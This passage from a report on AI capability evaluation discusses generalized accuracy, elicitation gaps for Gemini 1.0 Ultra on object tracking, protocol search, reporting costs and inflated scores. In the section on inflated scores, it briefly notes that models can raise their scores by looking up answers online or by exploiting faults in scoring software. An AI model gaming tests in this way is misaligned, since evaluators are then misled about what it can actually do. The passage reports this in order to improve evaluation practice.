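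| Every question right 83% of the time | 3.8 | 1.2 | 3.8 | 1.2 |

The penguin task is closer to the first case and Formal Fallacies to the second, a difference that a plain average of 83% doesn't show. An evaluator with money for more model calls should spend it on new questions for the penguin task, but repeated attempts would help more on Formal Fallacies.

Keller and colleagues tested 22 models on three benchmarks and estimated generalized accuracy, meaning accuracy on the kind of question a benchmark samples, with a regression that treats each question's difficulty as a random draw. This gave narrower intervals than simple averages but relies on more assumptions. On GPQA Diamond, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. A company could then correctly report that its model did better on the benchmark's 198 questions, but would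 have weaker grounds for calling it better at science questions of this kind.

Evaluators have to report the variation between protocols separately, because neither kind of accuracy accounts for a change of prompt. For example, Ultra's direct score on object tracking would have a narrow interval under both definitions, but both intervals would be about 60 points away from its score with written steps.

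### A report on one model and one test

Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, suggests asking what any AI safety evaluation measured and what claims that measurement supports. Someone who picks Vientiane from a list of four cities gives different evidence of knowing the capital of Laos than someone who names it without a list.

The table below applies these questions to Michelman and colleagues' results for Gemini 1.0 Ultra on object tracking. The ranges are 95% intervals for generalized accuracy, assuming the 750 test questions are independent.

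| What to report | Value | What an evaluator can say |
|---|---|---|
| Chance level | About 20%, inferred from the number of questions | A score near 20% is no evidence of tracking. |
| Default score | 16% ± 3, with a greedy direct prompt and 1 call per question | With this prompt, Ultra did no better than guessing. |
| Score with a request to reason | 78% ± 3, with 2 calls per question | Ultra can answer most questions of this kind if it writes out its steps. |
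| Best score found | 93% ± 2, with 20 calls per question and 60,000 calls beforehand | With ten agents and a bank of stored solutions, Ultra answered about nine in ten questions correctly. |
| Protocols searched | 29 combinations of prompts, exemplars and agents | Other protocols might do better still. |
| Elicitation gap | 77 ± 3 points | The direct prompt greatly understated what Ultra could do with written steps and examples. |

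An evaluator who reports the best score should also say that the same questions were used to choose the protocol and to score it. If the five protocols that scored 90% or more were equally good, picking the highest score would overstate the true accuracy by at most about one percentage point. That is negligible next to a 77-point gap, but it would matter in a close comparison with another model.

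Reporting the number of calls also changes which protocol looks best. A single agent with random exemplars from a bank of stored solutions scored 92%, using 2 calls per question after about 6,000 calls to build the bank. The ten-agent vote scored one point higher, which is within the margin of error, but used ten times as many calls. Someone who saw only the accuracy figures would probably choose the vote.

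A complete report would also list what is unknown. Here, that includes the wording of the direct prompt, the number of unreadable responses and the accuracy for each number of objects. Without that breakdown of accuracy, an evaluator cannot claim that Ultra reliably follows the longest sequences of swaps, though a reader might infer this from the 93% score.

The table does not support the claim that Ultra cannot track objects, which someone with only the direct score might have made. It also does not show that Ultra is better at tracking than a competitor with a default score of 80%. That comparison would require trying similar protocols on the competitor.

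### Cost, ordinary users and inflated scores

One objection to full reporting is that it takes too much work. Most of that work is in trying protocols. Recording the settings adds little, since the software that runs a test already has the prompt, temperature and token limit and can save them with the results. Reuel and colleagues collect such details automatically because evaluators have rarely adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

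The search can also require few model calls. On object tracking, testing both a direct prompt and a request to reason takes 3 calls per question in total and reveals most of the gap. A pilot on 100 questions would take 300 calls and give each score a standard error of about 4 points, which is precise enough to detect a difference that large.

The Network likewise recommends small runs before a full one, but it leaves open whether lower-compute versions of an evaluation count as good practice. A small search is reasonable for choosing a model for a product, but it is much harder to defend when a developer wants to conclude from a low score that a model lacks a dangerous ability.

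Publishing a prompt that brings out a dangerous ability could help someone misuse it. The evaluator can instead publish the scores, the budget and the number and kinds of protocols, and give the exact prompts to a regulator or outside reviewer. The EU code allows such details to be left out of public summaries where publishing them would weaken a developer's safety measures.

A second objection is that ordinary users never see the best prompt. This is a good reason not to report the best score alone. If a product sends the model a direct prompt, the direct score better predicts what its users will get. But companies that build products can choose the prompt for all their users, and people with harmful aims may work hard to find a good one. AISI points out that malicious actors differ in elicitation skill, subject expertise and access to computing power. Reporting the default score, the score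 after a simple request to reason, and the best score found lets readers use the figure closest to their case.

None of those scores measures how much a model helps the person using it. Uplift studies are designed to measure this by comparing people who have access to an AI system with people who have, for example, only internet search. NIST opened a separate draft on such studies, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), for comment in November 2026.

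The most serious objection is that scores under optimised prompts are easy to inflate. Held-out questions remove the effect of luck only if the evaluator leaves them alone until the end. An evaluator could look at them early or leave failed settings out of the record, and readers couldn't tell. Models can also inflate scores by finding the answers online or exploiting a fault in the scoring software. The Network therefore advises evaluators to switch off internet access where a test doesn't need it and to check transcripts for cheating.

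Preregistration would help, since an evaluator who has published a plan in advance cannot quietly change it after seeing the results. Having someone else repeat the evaluation would help more. Both seem rare. None of the 635 benchmarks in Reuel and colleagues' collection had a link to a preregistered plan, although their software may have missed some, and fewer than 2% of model-benchmark pairs had results from more than one party.

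In safety testing, a developer that wants to release a model can benefit from a low score on a dangerous ability, so it has a reason to search too little for settings that raise the score. METR improves the protocol on practice tasks and then runs a separate final test, which reduces the risk of inflated scores but does not make a developer search hard enough. A record of every setting tried helps with both problems. Readers can ask for a score on fresh questions if the developer reported the best of 200 prompts, or for a better search if it concluded that the model was incapable after trying only three.
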